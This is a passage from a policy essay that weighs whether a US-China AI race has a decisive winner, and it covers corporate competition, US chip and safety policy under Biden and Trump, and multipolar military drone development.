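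The main challenge to their view is that AI could improve itself, turning a short lead into a long one. They reply that this requires exponential gains, that technologies usually meet diminishing returns, and that rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. Their expectation is reasonable given past technologies, but that history is weak evidence of how fast AI can improve itself. A rival that needed a year to reach the same stage might also find that the leader had already used its advantage.

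Companies can feel pressure to cut corners even if the AI race has no finish line. A company that leads for three months can win customers and investors, and its competitors know it. Google, for example, hurried to answer ChatGPT because it feared for its own business, not because it wanted to beat China. So companies would still be racing each other even if governments only talked about racing.

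For states, the sceptics have a better case. If a lead in AI never becomes decisive, a government that falls behind loses little, and contest sensitivity between the two blocs is low. The US government's conduct since 2025 suggests that it is undecided about whether a lead would be decisive. It has allowed sales of advanced chips to China, which it would hardly do if it were certain that the first AGI would settle who rules the world. But it has also restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, which it would not do if it thought a lead made little difference.

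Bad arguments about an AI race can still affect policy. Hegseth's order remains in effect whether or not the race exists. If the Senate had voted differently, American states would have lost the power to regulate AI for ten years because of a competition that may have no winner.

### One race without a comparison

Nobody can observe how the same companies would have behaved with five leading states instead of two. Anthropic might have kept its promise or dropped it sooner. The most serious dangers also rarely leave evidence in so short a time. If a two-bloc race carried a 5 percent chance of disaster each year, the chance of two years without one would still be about 90 percent.

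The number of leading states stayed at two from 2023 to 2026, but American policy changed a great deal. Biden required safety reports and opened talks with China, while Trump cancelled the reports, let the talks lapse and then resumed them. The number of leading states cannot explain these changes, and the president's views explain them better. Having two leading states may still affect policy, since both presidents restricted chip sales to China, but it leaves room for presidents to choose different policies.

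The race to build military drones is closer to multipolar, since Turkey, Israel, Iran, Russia and Ukraine build them as well as the United States and China. Russia and Ukraine have been among the quickest to let drones attack without a person's approval. But they were at war with each other, so even here it is hard to separate the effect of having many competitors from the effect of having one enemy.
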